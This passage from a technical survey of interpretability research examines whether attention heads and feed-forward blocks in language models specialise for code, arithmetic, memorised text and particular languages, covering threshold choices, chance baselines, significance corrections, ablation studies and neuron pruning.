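The top 20% of 1,024 heads is 205 heads. Two random sets of that size share about 41 heads on average and usually between 31 and 51, which gives a Jaccard overlap between 0.08 and 0.14. An overlap of 0.12 between code and web text would therefore be no evidence that the two domains rely on the same heads.

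With very small sets, a modest overlap can be strong evidence that the sets are related. Bair and colleagues found that two of the top five heads for GSM8K in Llama 3.1 8B were also in the top five for Arithmetic, another mathematics benchmark. The two sets share only two of their eight distinct heads, an overlap of $2/8 = 0.25$, but two random sets of five would share at least two heads only about once in 5,300 draws.

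With a minimum score, the two sets may differ in size, which limits how much they can overlap. If 50 heads pass on code and 200 pass on web text, the overlap cannot exceed 0.25, even if all 50 also pass on web text.

Random selection is also a lenient baseline. Some heads score high on almost any text, so two unrelated domains should share more heads than two random sets would. A comparison of code with web text therefore also needs a baseline like the one Bayat Makou and colleagues used, which measures the overlap between separate samples of the same domain.

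The other calculation concerns significance tests. Suppose a researcher tests each of 1,024 heads for a difference between code and web text, and calls a difference significant if it would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. If no head differs at all, the expected number of false positives is

$$1{,}024 \times 0.05 \approx 51$$

A figure with 51 code-specific heads could therefore be entirely noise. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, giving $0.05/1{,}024 \approx 0.00005$ per head, which keeps the chance of one or more false positives at most 5%. However, it may miss real but small differences. It also takes more computing, because a test that shuffles the data needs at least 20,479 shuffles to return a p-value that low. A less strict option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the heads reported.

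A difference can pass a corrected test and still be small. If each average has a standard error of 1.6% of its value, as it can with 1,000 texts, a 5% difference between domains is already significant at the ordinary level. With ten times as many texts, it would also pass at the corrected level. A 5% difference is hardly specialisation, so a rule for identifying domain-specific heads needs a minimum difference as well as a significance test.

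### Checking whether a result depends on the threshold

The most direct check is to repeat the analysis with other thresholds. Bektursun varied how many heads could pass the English cutoff and counted how many of the four named heads passed. The last column gives the probability that at least as many of four random heads would pass.

| Heads that pass | Named heads among them | Probability by chance |
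|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 0.280 |
| 25 | 2 | 0.083 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.012 |
| 31 | 4 | 0.0006 |
| 38 (the chosen cutoff) | 4 | 0.0013 |
| 45 | 4 | 0.0027 |

The result is convincing when at least the top 30 heads count as important, and weak when fewer do. The named heads rank 4th, 19th, 29th and 31st of the 192, so three of them score high but are not near the top. Someone who counted only the top 25 would have reported no clear connection between the two measurements.

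Bektursun says the 1.5 cutoff was fixed in advance, and also ran a test that does not rely on this. The test shuffled the scores among the heads 10,000 times and let each shuffle use the best of three cutoffs and three kinds of attention score, which raised the probability to 0.013. However, it left out one of the five heads that had ranked among the two most critical for some task. That head was 114th on the English measure. Bektursun also reports a probability of 0.006 that at least four of five random heads would pass the chosen cutoff. A test that allowed for both the omitted head and the choice of cutoff would give a probability above 0.013.

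Looking at all the scores, including those that fail the threshold, gives information that a sweep may miss. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* reports results for every possible number of edges instead of choosing one, and plots the scores of edges inside and outside the known circuit for the Mary and John task. Only six edges outside the circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. A cutoff there would wrongly include few edges, and the plot also helps show which circuit edges it would miss. The equivalent for a domain profile is a scatter plot of each component's score on web text against its score on code. This would show heads that lose importance as clearly as heads that gain it.

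Bootstrap intervals, computed by recalculating the profile on resampled texts, show which components are close to the cutoff. For example, two heads might both average 0.016 on code, just above the 0.015 cutoff. If one contributes steadily and has a standard error of 1.6% of its mean, it will pass in practically every resample. If the other responds only to rare constructions and has a standard error of 9.5% of its mean, it will pass in about three quarters of them. Reporting those percentages is more informative than marking both heads as important. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest that a circuit search should return a probability distribution over possible circuits instead of a single circuit.

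Resampling cannot show what would happen with a different kind of text. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, present a search method that makes circuits more stable when the sample changes. They explain the changes caused by rephrasing differently, saying that prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits. A narrow bootstrap interval on one set of arithmetic prompts therefore does not mean that the same heads would pass the threshold on arithmetic in another format.

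### Baselines and tests for a selected set

Researchers can test whether the components selected by a threshold are better than an arbitrary set, but the result depends on what they compare them with. Bektursun removed one of the named heads, head 28 in layer 26, from a system trained to control a simulated robot arm using that layer. Success fell from 63.3% to 10.0%. Removing a head with a low English score from the same layer reduced success only to 46.7%, so the drop was 3.2 times as large for the named head. Across five training runs, this ratio averaged 1.82.

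The ratio in the original run was only 1.2 when the comparison was with three heads with similarly large output weights, which shows how much a single control head can exaggerate a result. Three other heads in the layer did more damage than the named one, and across all 32, heads with higher English scores tended to do less damage. The two measurements match in the 192 heads, but they don't rank the heads within this layer the same way.

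Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned such comparisons into formal tests. They applied three strict ones to six circuits:

- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random example.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is removed, the remaining model's performance is unrelated to the full model's.
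- *Minimality*: removing any edge changes the result more than removing an irrelevant edge would. To estimate the effect of irrelevant edges, Shi and colleagues add random paths to the circuit and remove an edge from those. They apply the Bonferroni correction across the edges they test.

Two circuits that researchers had built into small models by hand passed all three tests. Of the four found in trained models, the induction circuit passed independence and minimality, the Python documentation circuit passed only minimality, and the circuits for the Mary and John task and for completing years failed all three. Removing about 20% of the edges from the Mary and John circuit, or 50% from the years circuit, would not make it less faithful, so the size of even a well-studied circuit is a poor guide to how many components a task needs.

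Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with 100 random ones. At their settings, a circuit passed if it beat at least 96 of them, which supports the claim that it would beat more than 90% of all such random circuits. The Mary and John circuit and the year circuit failed the strict tests but were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so they are far from arbitrary.

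A small sample makes a strict test easier to pass, because a circuit passes when the data fail to show a problem. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real problems. In their removal tests on the Mary and John task and the year task, replacing all of the model's activations with those from a contrasting prompt oddly did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. This did not happen when they replaced activations with zeros.

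For a domain profile, the simplest version of these tests would compare the increase in loss on code from removing the reported code heads with the increases from removing each of 100 random sets of heads. Each random set should have as many heads in each layer as the code set, because removing heads from early layers can do more general damage.

Finally, researchers should choose components using one set of texts and measure their effect on another. The highest of 1,024 noisy measurements is likely to be high partly by luck. If no head mattered and the measured losses varied by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the largest would still be about 6.5 points. Measuring that head again on new questions would bring the figure back towards zero.

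Bair and colleagues choose mathematics and code heads with 100 questions, then measure how much disabling those heads lowers scores on the full datasets and on other benchmarks. In Llama 3.1 8B, disabling the heads found with GSM8K lowered the Arithmetic score by 60.2 points, and disabling those found with Arithmetic lowered the GSM8K score by 37.2. Disabling the code heads found with MBPP lowered the HumanEval score by 15.9. Luck in the original sample of questions cannot explain losses that large on other benchmarks.

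### What to state when reporting a threshold

A reader can judge a claim about important or domain-specific components only if the report gives:

- the exact rule, and whether it applies to single tokens, averages over texts or differences between domains
- whether the rule decides what counts as important or only what a figure shows, and whether it treats all domains and both directions of change alike
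- how many heads and how many feed-forward blocks pass in each domain, counted separately
- why the researchers chose that value, which others they tried, and whether they chose it before seeing the results
- the overlap expected by chance and the overlap between repeated samples of one domain, next to any overlap between domains
- the number of components tested, with the correction for multiple tests
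- which texts served to select the components and which served to measure their effect
- the scores of all components, with their uncertainty, in a file that others can download, so that anyone can apply a different threshold.

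## How attention heads differ between general text, code, arithmetic and other languages

Ferrando and Voita (2024) found that the Llama 2-7B heads most active on addition are among the least active on C4, a dataset of general web text. They also found that addition, code and non-English text each activate a different group of heads. They measured how active each head was, while studies from 2025 and 2026 removed heads from other models to test which ones those models' performance depends on.

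### The pattern in Llama 2-7B

On C4, the most important heads perform functions that almost any text requires. Ferrando and Voita call a head a previous-token head if, in at least 70% of cases, more than half of its contribution comes from the token just before the current one. Almost all of these heads are by far the most important in their layers. Heads that merge the pieces of split words are also among the most important in the lower layers.

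The contrast between C4 and addition may partly reflect the token mix, since addition prompts contain far more digits.

Comparing addition with subtraction is more informative because the prompts probably differ in little besides the operation. Mostly the same heads are important for both tasks. Ferrando and Voita suggest that the heads that stand out on only one task might be involved in reasoning, not just in processing a type of text, but the 0.015 cutoff may make those heads look more specialised than they are.

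Between languages they found no such division, only heads for non-English text in general.

### What two code heads write

A head's score does not show what information it adds. For that, Ferrando and Voita examined $W_{OV}$, the fixed matrix that turns the vector a head reads into the vector it writes. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into simple parts:

$$x\,W_{OV} = \sum_{i=1}^{128} (x\,u_i)\,\sigma_i\,v_i^{\top}$$

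The product $x\,u_i$ measures how well the input $x$ matches a pattern $u_i$. The head then writes the vector $v_i$, scaled by that match and by the singular value $\sigma_i$. There are at most 128 parts because the head shrinks its input to 128 numbers along the way. They are ordered from largest $\sigma_i$ to smallest. Multiplying $v_i$ by the matrix that produces the model's final token scores shows which tokens the part promotes.

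The table shows some of the top tokens for two heads that score high on code. L19H17 means head 17 in layer 19.

| Head | Part | Tokens among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| L19H17 | 4 | return, Returns, returning, returned, a Chinese character with a similar meaning |
| L19H17 | 6 | function, functions, {}, junit, cursor, API |
| L17H25 | 1 | userId, groupId, filename, className, artifactId |
| L17H25 | 2 | iOS, Xcode, Apple, iPhone, Mac |
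| L17H25 | 3 | java, JVM, instanceof, Servlet, scala |
| L17H25 | 6 | android, Xcode, apk, kt |

These lists match the scores well. Heads that are active on code can also write vectors that promote programming vocabulary, although the vocabulary L17H25 promotes covers technology more broadly.

The evidence is selective. For L19H17, the published lists cover only parts 4 and 6, and they are not compared with lists for heads that score low on code, which might be equally coherent. The signs of $u_i$ and $v_i$ are also ambiguous, because reversing both leaves their product unchanged. When $x\,u_i$ is negative, part 4 of L19H17 pushes "return" down instead of up. The weights alone do not show which direction is more common on real code, or what later layers do with the result.

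The evidence for the two non-English heads is mixed. L23H6 promotes pieces of Russian, Chinese, Japanese, Italian and French words, as expected. L13H17 promotes tokens such as "Queensland", "Sydney", "Malays" and "£", which relate to places and currencies but are also common in English text.

### Removing five heads from six models

Bair and colleagues used compressed sensing to find five heads per task in three Llama models and three of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. The table shows how scores changed when they set those heads to zero. The drops in score are averages over three random seeds, and the general score is the average of four benchmarks of language understanding and knowledge. The shares are the points lost divided by the original score.

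| Model | MBPP before | Points lost | Share lost | General points lost | GSM8K before | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.2 | 6.9 | 21% | 1.2 | 32.9 | 22.8 | 69% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.2 | 10.4 | 23% | 1.0 | 65.7 | 40.8 | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.4 | 11.7 | 20% | 0.7 | 78.5 | 40.6 | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 53.6 | 49.0 | 91% | 1.8 | 63.5 | 31.7 | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37.6 | 34.9 | 93% | 3.7 | 82.6 | 60.5 | 73% |
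| Qwen 2.5 14B | 36.0 | 36.0 | 100% | 2.2 | 45.8 | 23.3 | 51% |

The table shows how much scores on the general benchmarks fell when the code heads were removed. Removing the mathematics heads lowered scores on the same four benchmarks by between 0.2 and 1.3 points.

In every model, a few heads matter much more for the target task than for general language. The effect of removing the code heads depends mainly on the model family. Without them, the Llama models still solve about four fifths of the coding problems they solved before, while the Qwen models solve almost none.

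It is unclear whether the Qwen models lose the ability to program. The 14B model scored zero in all three repeats, which could also happen if it stopped writing answers in a form the benchmark can run. A second coding benchmark would help distinguish these explanations, but the published Qwen results include only MBPP.

Removing the code heads from Qwen 2.5 7B lowered its average score on general benchmarks by 3.7 points, but the losses varied widely between tests. Its score fell by 9.1 points on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a short passage, but by only 0.6 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

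In Llama 3.1 8B, coding depends less on any single head than mathematics does. Removing the first head on the mathematics list lowered the GSM8K score by 28.1 points, but removing the first head on the code list lowered the MBPP score by only 1.4 points. The search results show the same difference. Bair and colleagues ran four kinds of search for each task, and all four returned L16H21 and L15H13 for GSM8K. For MBPP, the four searches returned 16 different heads, and only L24H31 appeared in all four.

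No head appears on both the GSM8K and MBPP lists for this model. That agrees with the separate groups in Llama 2-7B, but it is weak evidence because the lists contain only 11 and 16 distinct heads out of 1,024, and two random sets of those sizes would share about 0.2 heads on average. Removing the code heads and measuring mathematics performance would be a better test, but the detailed results don't include it.

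### Whether the heads matter on other benchmarks

Removing the heads found with MBPP lowers Llama 3.1 8B's HumanEval score by 15.9 points, compared with 2.7 for removing five random heads. The loss is only 4.0 points in the 3B model and 2.0 in the 1B model, where it is about the size of the variation between seeds.

The 1B model also differs from the larger ones in mathematics. Removing the GSM8K heads lowers the score on Arithmetic, a set of plain calculations, by more than 50 points in the two larger models, but by only 2.0 in the 1B model. The two searches found no heads in common in the 1B model, but two in each of the larger models. The heads that the 1B model needs for word problems may therefore have little to do with calculating.

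### Universal heads

Bair and colleagues found 12 universal heads in total, all in the first two layers, across every model except Qwen 2.5 3B. The table shows how much the score changed when they removed one head. They count layers and heads from zero, so L1H29 is in the second layer.

| Model | Head | Mathematics | Code | Swearing and rhyming | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | L1H29 | −81.3 | −63.4 | +0.3 | −37.9 |
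| Llama 3.1 8B | L0H31 | −5.8 | −47.0 | −6.7 | −13.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | L0H3 | −40.5 | −43.5 | +21.3 | −5.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | L0H27 | −19.7 | −44.5 | +0.2 | −1.9 |

The clearest case is attention head L1H29 in Llama 3.1 8B. Without it, the model answers every MBPP question with the same function, which checks whether a number is prime, and on GSM8K it often repeats one sentence of its working. But the model's performance on swearing and rhyming hardly changes.

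The label fits other heads less well. Removing L0H31 damages code about eight times as much as mathematics and reduces the HumanEval score to zero. The head attends overwhelmingly to the beginning-of-text token, and Bair and colleagues suggest that it may help later heads direct attention there.

L0H27 in Qwen 2.5 14B is even harder to call universal. Removing it lowers general performance by 1.9 points, slightly less than removing the five heads that Bair and colleagues classify as specific to code. It could count as a head for code and mathematics under their definition of a specific head. Their filter depends on how many tasks a head matters for, so it can put a head that serves two domains in the same category as one the whole model depends on.

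Some heads are specific to a format. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing L0H14 lowers MMLU from 60.4% to 23.7%, about chance for four options. It has a similar effect on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Yet the model scores as well as before on another multiple-choice science test, and loses only 1.3 points on GSM8K. Testing only biology would probably have made L0H14 look like a biology head. Bair and colleagues found a similar head in the 1B model, but none in the 8B model.

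Counting heads can also overstate how many separate parts a task relies on. In all six models, groups of heads share key and value matrices, which determine what a head can match and what it can copy. Several heads on the task lists belong to the same group. For example, three of the five GSM8K heads in Qwen 2.5 3B are in one layer and may be using the same information in slightly different ways.

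### Whether larger models localise more

Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models localise capabilities more strongly, because removing five heads lowers their scores by more points. In the Llama models, the drop on code grows with model size, from 6.9 to 10.4 to 11.7 points. The drop on mathematics grows from 22.8 points in the 1B model to about 41 in both larger models.

The Qwen models don't follow this pattern. The smallest loses the most points on code, and the largest, the 14B model, loses the fewest on mathematics. The 14B model originally scored 36.0 on code, so it could not have lost more than that. This limit does not explain its mathematics result, because it kept about half its original score there.

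Even in the Llama models, much of the trend comes from larger models starting with higher scores. As a share of the original score, the loss on code stays almost constant at 20–23%, and the loss on mathematics falls from 69% to 52% as the models grow. By this measure, only the loss on code in the Qwen models rises steadily, from 91% to 100%, and it had hardly any room to rise.

Another reason for caution is that the 14B model's original scores were lower than the 7B model's on both tasks, which suggests that the test set-up did not suit it. The heads found in larger Llama models also matter on a second benchmark, which is stronger evidence for an effect of size, although it covers only three models from one family.

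### Heads for memorised text

In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) compared domains using text that models had memorised. They studied 20 models from six families whose training data are public. They gave each model 32 tokens from its training data and counted the passage as memorised if the model reproduced the next 32 tokens exactly.

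They then replaced one head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer and generated the passage again, counting the head as important if many tokens changed. For each domain, they tested 10,000 memorised passages in models of up to 7 billion parameters and 2,500 in larger ones. They took the top 20% of heads in each domain and measured the Jaccard overlap between domains, which would be about 11% for random sets.

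The table gives the average overlaps for the 18 models with published figures, in order of size.

| Family | Sizes | Overlap between domains | Overlap within a domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1B, 2.8B, 6.9B, 12B | 46.2%, 17.0%, 19.7%, 15.0% | 58%, 70%, 66%, 68% |
| OLMo1 | 1B, 7B | 28.6%, 24.4% | 58%, 80% |
| OLMo2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | 52.1%, 22.0%, 18.9%, 20.8% | 58%, 82%, 88%, 91% |
| OLMo3 | 7B, 32B | 22.5%, 22.5% | 94%, 97% |
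| OpenLLaMA | 3B, 7B, 13B | 17.2%, 18.0%, 17.7% | 75%, 84%, 84% |
| StarCoder | 1B, 3B, 7B | 18.4%, 15.7%, 13.6% | 95%, 95%, 97% |

In every model, the important heads overlap more within a domain than between domains, usually by a wide margin. A few heads are important in almost every domain. In the OpenLLaMA models, 0.4–0.8% of heads are in the top 20% for all six domains, compared with less than 0.01% expected by chance.

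Chen and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that domains share fewer heads as models grow. The large drops in overlap are between the 1B models of Pythia and OLMo2 and the next size up. The overlap rises again in Pythia 6.9B and OLMo2 32B, and it barely changes with size in OLMo3 or OpenLLaMA. Only StarCoder shows a steady decline over three sizes.

The formula for the importance score is also a problem. As printed, it is

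$$IM = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(p_k = t_k)$$

where $t_k$ is a token of the original passage and $p_k$ is the token the model produces without the head. This is the share of tokens that stay the same, so an important head would score low. The text describes a high score as a sign of importance, and an appendix interprets a score of 0.15 as 15% of tokens changing.

The formula is probably a misprint. First-layer heads score about 0.15 on average in OLMo1 1B and 0.05 in OLMo1 7B. Under the printed formula, these scores would mean that removing a single head changes 85–95% of a passage, with more damage in the larger model. If the software followed the printed formula, however, the overlaps would describe the least important heads.

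The gap between the two columns may also be exaggerated. The within-domain figures compare pairs of single passages, while the other column appears to compare whole domains. Each passage has 32 tokens, so a head's score can take only 33 values, and many of a model's hundreds of heads must tie. If most heads have no effect when removed individually, the top 20% will include many with a score of zero. Software that breaks ties by a head's position in the model would then select many of the same heads for every passage. Larger models may produce more of these ties, since removing one head tends to change less. This could partly explain why the within-domain overlap grows with model size.

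The comparison between domains is less affected by this weakness, because averages over thousands of passages rarely tie. In OLMo2 13B, two collections of mathematical text overlapped more than most pairs. In Pythia 12B, a collection of mainly non-English proceedings from the European Parliament overlapped by about 30% with both code and mathematics, twice the model's average. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model memorises all three through fixed patterns rather than meaning. The groups for code, mathematics and other languages are therefore less separate in Pythia 12B than they appear in Llama 2-7B, at least for memorised text.

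### Heads shared between programming languages

The StarCoder models were trained only on code, and their heads were compared across 21 programming and markup languages. The top 20% of heads for two languages overlap by an average of 18.4% in the 1B model and 13.6% in the 7B model, not much above the 11% expected by chance. In the 7B model, about 1% of heads are in the top 20% for more than half of the languages, compared with about 0.1% expected by chance. So the languages share some important heads, but no head is in the top 20% for more than 70% of the languages.

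No pair of programming languages in the 7B model overlaps by more than 19%, while the closest pair in the 1B model overlaps by 67%. It would be surprising if the languages really had so little in common inside the 7B model, because they include JavaScript and TypeScript. TypeScript is an extension of JavaScript, so the two use nearly the same syntax.

The memorised passages may explain the low figures. Reciting a particular licence notice or configuration file could depend on heads that have little to do with the programming language. Without a baseline from separate samples of one language, the results are weak evidence that each programming language has its own heads.

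L17H25, one of the code heads in Llama 2-7B, has separate parts for the vocabulary of Java, Apple software and Android, so its average score on code could depend on how much of each the sample contains.

### Heads for single languages

Models trained on more non-English text than Llama 2-7B may still have attention heads specific to a single language. *Focusing on Language* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) looked for such heads in three models with some multilingual training: Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Aya-23-8B, which was optimised for 23 languages.

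They scored heads on Wikipedia articles with a version of the gate method from Michel and colleagues:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\;\left|\xi_h\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| \cdot \mathbb{1}\!\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} < 0\right)\right]$$

As before, $\xi_h$ is the gate on head $h$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The last factor is 1 when opening the gate further would lower the loss and 0 otherwise, so the score includes only texts on which the head helps.

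Some heads scored high in every language. Removing these general heads, about 1% of the total in Aya and 5% in Llama, lowered average summary quality from 78.5 to 66.2 in Aya and from 66.3 to 49.6 in Llama. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads made almost no difference.

For each language, Liu and colleagues then took the top 2% of heads, leaving out the general ones. The table shows how much the model's perplexity on each language rose when they removed that language's heads. These increases are calculated from the published values.

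| Model | English | Most affected language | That language with random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | 17% | Chinese, 63% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20% | Indonesian, 117% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B | 13% | Thai, 77% | under 1% |

In almost every case, removing a language's heads hurt that language more than the others. In all three models, English was the least affected by losing its own heads. It may rely more on the general heads, which Liu and colleagues had excluded from the lists.

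Removing the top 5% of English heads from Mistral also changed the language of its answers. The full model often summarised non-English texts in English, and only 35% of its summaries of Vietnamese articles were in Vietnamese. Removing the heads raised that share to 100%. The quality score for those summaries rose from 50.2 to 80.3, mainly because a summary in the wrong language scores badly.

These results show that removing a small set of heads can affect one language much more than others, but not that any one head serves a single language. Liu and colleagues excluded only the heads that were important in every language they tested, so a head that matters for both Spanish and Portuguese could be on both lists. The heads were also removed in sets, not one at a time.

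The finding for Llama 2-7B is therefore compatible with theirs, especially since the 0.015 cutoff could have excluded weaker heads. Unlike the FLORES translations, Wikipedia articles in different languages also cover different subjects, so some of the apparent specialisation in the newer models may come from subject matter. However, this can't easily explain why removing English heads changes the language of a summary.

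Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, matched the content more closely by studying one function, retrieval, across languages. They hid a translated sentence in a long text and asked a question that required the model to copy from it. They counted a head as a retrieval head if, for at least 1% of the sentence's tokens, it attended to the token in the hidden sentence that the model was currently writing.

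They tested English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Afrikaans:

| Model | Retrieval heads | Used in all five languages | Used in only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 203 | 57.6% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 183 | 45.9% | 12.0% |
| Phi-3.5 3B | 212 | 41.5% | 25.9% |

For this function, heads are much more often shared between languages than specific to one. Most of the single-language heads in Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, are for English. The 1% threshold probably inflates the number of single-language heads, since some will fall just short of it in the other languages.

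Patel and colleagues also looked for heads that connect two languages. They wrote the hidden sentence in English, asked for the answer in another language, and identified heads that attend to the English word while the model writes its translation. For English answers, they used a Chinese sentence instead. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the strongest of these heads are mostly in the middle layers, and they rank similarly across target languages.

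The model needs these heads even when the question and the answer are in the same language. Disabling the top 25 for each language lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of reasoning problems by an average of 37.3 points, compared with 19.5 for the top 25 retrieval heads. The effect varied widely between languages. On one of the two sets, accuracy in German fell from 30.9% to 2.4%, while accuracy in Chinese fell only from 31.4% to 24.8%.

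## How feed-forward blocks differ between domains

On general text, the feed-forward blocks of Llama 2-7B matter most in the lower layers and the last layer. Ferrando and Voita suggest that the lower layers extract general information from the input, while the higher layers do more specialised work. The last block makes the final change to the residual stream before the model computes its prediction, and its high importance score suggests this change is large.

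Other domains depart from this pattern in two ways. The last block scores much lower on non-English text than on the other domains, and some blocks score zero on addition and subtraction. Both findings compare the same block across domains, so the difference in scale between head scores and feed-forward scores does not affect them. Ferrando and Voita explain neither result. Because the score is a share, the last block could score lower on Russian than on English by adding the same amount to a longer vector.

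### What a near-zero share means

When a feed-forward block writes to the stream, the sum has only two terms, the existing vector $x$ and the block's output $f$. The distance from $f$ to the sum is then just the length of $x$, so the proximity formula simplifies to

$$\text{proximity}(f,\, x+f) = \max\big(0,\; \lVert x+f \rVert_1 - \lVert x \rVert_1\big)$$

A block therefore scores zero whenever its output leaves the stream no longer than it was, measured by the L1 norm. Suppose the stream is $(4,2)$, which has a length of 6:

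| Block writes | New stream | New length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | $(4,2)$ | 6 | 0 |
| $(-1,1)$ | $(3,3)$ | 6 | 0 |
| $(-2,0)$ | $(2,2)$ | 4 | 0 |
| $(1,0)$ | $(5,2)$ | 7 | 1/7 |

Only the first block leaves the residual stream unchanged. The second changes the stream's direction and the third halves the stream's first number, but neither is credited with any importance.

The scores are never negative, so they cannot cancel when averaged. A block that averages zero on addition therefore scores zero on essentially every token, which is a consistent pattern in how the model handles those prompts. The block could be outputting almost nothing, or it could be removing information that later layers should not use. Measuring the length of its output would distinguish these cases, and removing the block would show whether the model needs it.

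Removal experiments show that feed-forward blocks matter for English grammar. In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) zeroed the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model one at a time while it rewrote sentences, for example from active to passive. The blocks accounted for 65% of the total effect on the probability of the correct token, and the heads for 35%. The blocks' larger share is unsurprising because they hold most of a layer's weights. The experiment covered only English, so it does not show whether the balance changes on code or arithmetic.

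### Why whole blocks hide specialised neurons

A block's output is a sum over its neurons, of which there are thousands:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_{n} a_n(x)\, w_n$$

Here $a_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$, and $w_n$ is the fixed output vector that it scales. The block's score depends only on the sum of these scaled vectors, so it can be the same on two domains that use entirely different neurons.

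Suppose the stream is again $(4,2)$. On code, one neuron writes $(2,0)$ and a second is inactive. On prose, the first is inactive and the second writes $(0,2)$. The block scores 1/4 both times, so its entries in the two profiles are identical. Removing the whole block would hurt performance on both domains, while removing the first neuron would hurt performance only on code.

This may be why whole blocks look general even if many of their neurons are specialised. It would also fit the earlier finding that accuracy fell after removing a much smaller share of OPT-66B's blocks than of its heads. Differences between whole blocks are therefore a poor guide to how specialised the neurons inside them are.

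### Pruning the neurons for code

In 2023, Nicholas Pochinkov, an independent researcher, tried to remove the ability to predict code from a model while keeping its other abilities. He used Meta's OPT models and Galactica, a family that Meta trained for scientific text. His general text was the Pile, a large mixed collection, and his code came from CodeParrot. For feed-forward blocks, the procedure was:

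1. Run the model on a sample of about 100,000 tokens from each dataset, and record how often each neuron has a positive activation.
2. Divide each neuron's frequency on code by its frequency on general text.
3. Delete a small percentage of neurons, starting with the highest ratios.
4. Measure how often the model still predicts the next token correctly on each dataset.
5. Repeat with the pruned model, because other neurons may take over from the deleted ones.

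He also ran the procedure in reverse, deleting the neurons that favour general text to keep only code. For attention, he pruned the individual numbers in a head's output before it is projected back to the residual stream, and called these neurons too. They can be negative in normal use, so he ranked them by other measures, such as how much they vary.

Each pruning run traces a path on a graph with code accuracy on one axis and general accuracy on the other. If pruning harms both equally, the path is a straight diagonal from the intact model down to zero. If pruning destroys coding ability first, general accuracy stays high until code accuracy reaches zero, and the path bulges away from the diagonal.

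Pochinkov summarised the path by the area under it, scaled so that the diagonal has an area of 1. If $c$ is code accuracy and $g(c)$ is general accuracy, both as fractions of their original values, this separability area can be written as

$$A = 2\int_0^1 g(c)\, dc, \qquad \text{separability} = 100 \times |1 - A|\,\%$$

The area is 2 if the model loses all its code accuracy before any general accuracy, and 0 if the reverse happens. Either extreme counts as 100% separability. The results were roughly as follows:

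| Abilities to separate | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Code and general text | 45–65% | 65–75% |
| Python and code in general | 0–20% | 20–35% |

In the smallest models, trying to remove Python ability while keeping other coding ability worked barely better than deleting neurons at random. This is unsurprising, since Python shares much of its vocabulary and structure with other programming languages.

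Pruning feed-forward neurons separated code from general text better than pruning attention neurons did. Pochinkov tentatively concluded that feed-forward layers are more task-specific and attention heads more general, but warned that this was particularly likely to be wrong. One reason for doubt is that he was unsure how to rank attention neurons. A poor ranking would delete the wrong neurons and make attention look general even if many of its neurons were specific to code. Pruning attention neurons also removed coding ability much more cleanly than it isolated it, in models of every size, and he could not fully explain the difference.

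He also cautioned that next-token accuracy is only a proxy for programming ability, and that the Pile contains code, which blurs the comparison. The area gives as much weight to models that have lost most of their accuracy as to models that still work, so he thought it would be more informative to look only at the early part of each path, where performance is still close to the original.

### The later selective-pruning study

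The follow-up paper addressed some of these problems. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, filtered out the Pile's GitHub text and added two more model families, Pythia and RoBERTa (a relative of BERT). They replaced activation frequency with the average size of a neuron's activation, and scored each neuron by

$$\text{Score}(n) = \frac{I_{\text{code}}(n)}{I_{\text{text}}(n) + \epsilon}, \qquad I_D(n) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p \in D} |a_n(p)|$$

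where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They then deleted 2% of the neurons at a time for 50 steps, recalculating the scores after each step.

In the largest OPT model tested, with 6.7 billion parameters, pruning could remove about 35% of code accuracy while reducing general accuracy by 5%, or about 80% while reducing it by 20%. Joining those two points to the ends of the path with straight lines gives a separability area of 1.63, or 63%, close to the range from 2023. The separation is less clean when measured by perplexity. Pruning that multiplied perplexity on code by 64 also doubled it on general text, which makes a model noticeably worse at ordinary language.

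The next table shows the largest gap, in points, between the drop in code accuracy and the drop in general accuracy for each kind of pruning. A larger gap means the pruning was more selective.

| Neurons removed | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B | RoBERTa-355M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 59.6 | 52.4 | 46.2 | 58.3 |
| Attention | 28.4 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 41.5 |

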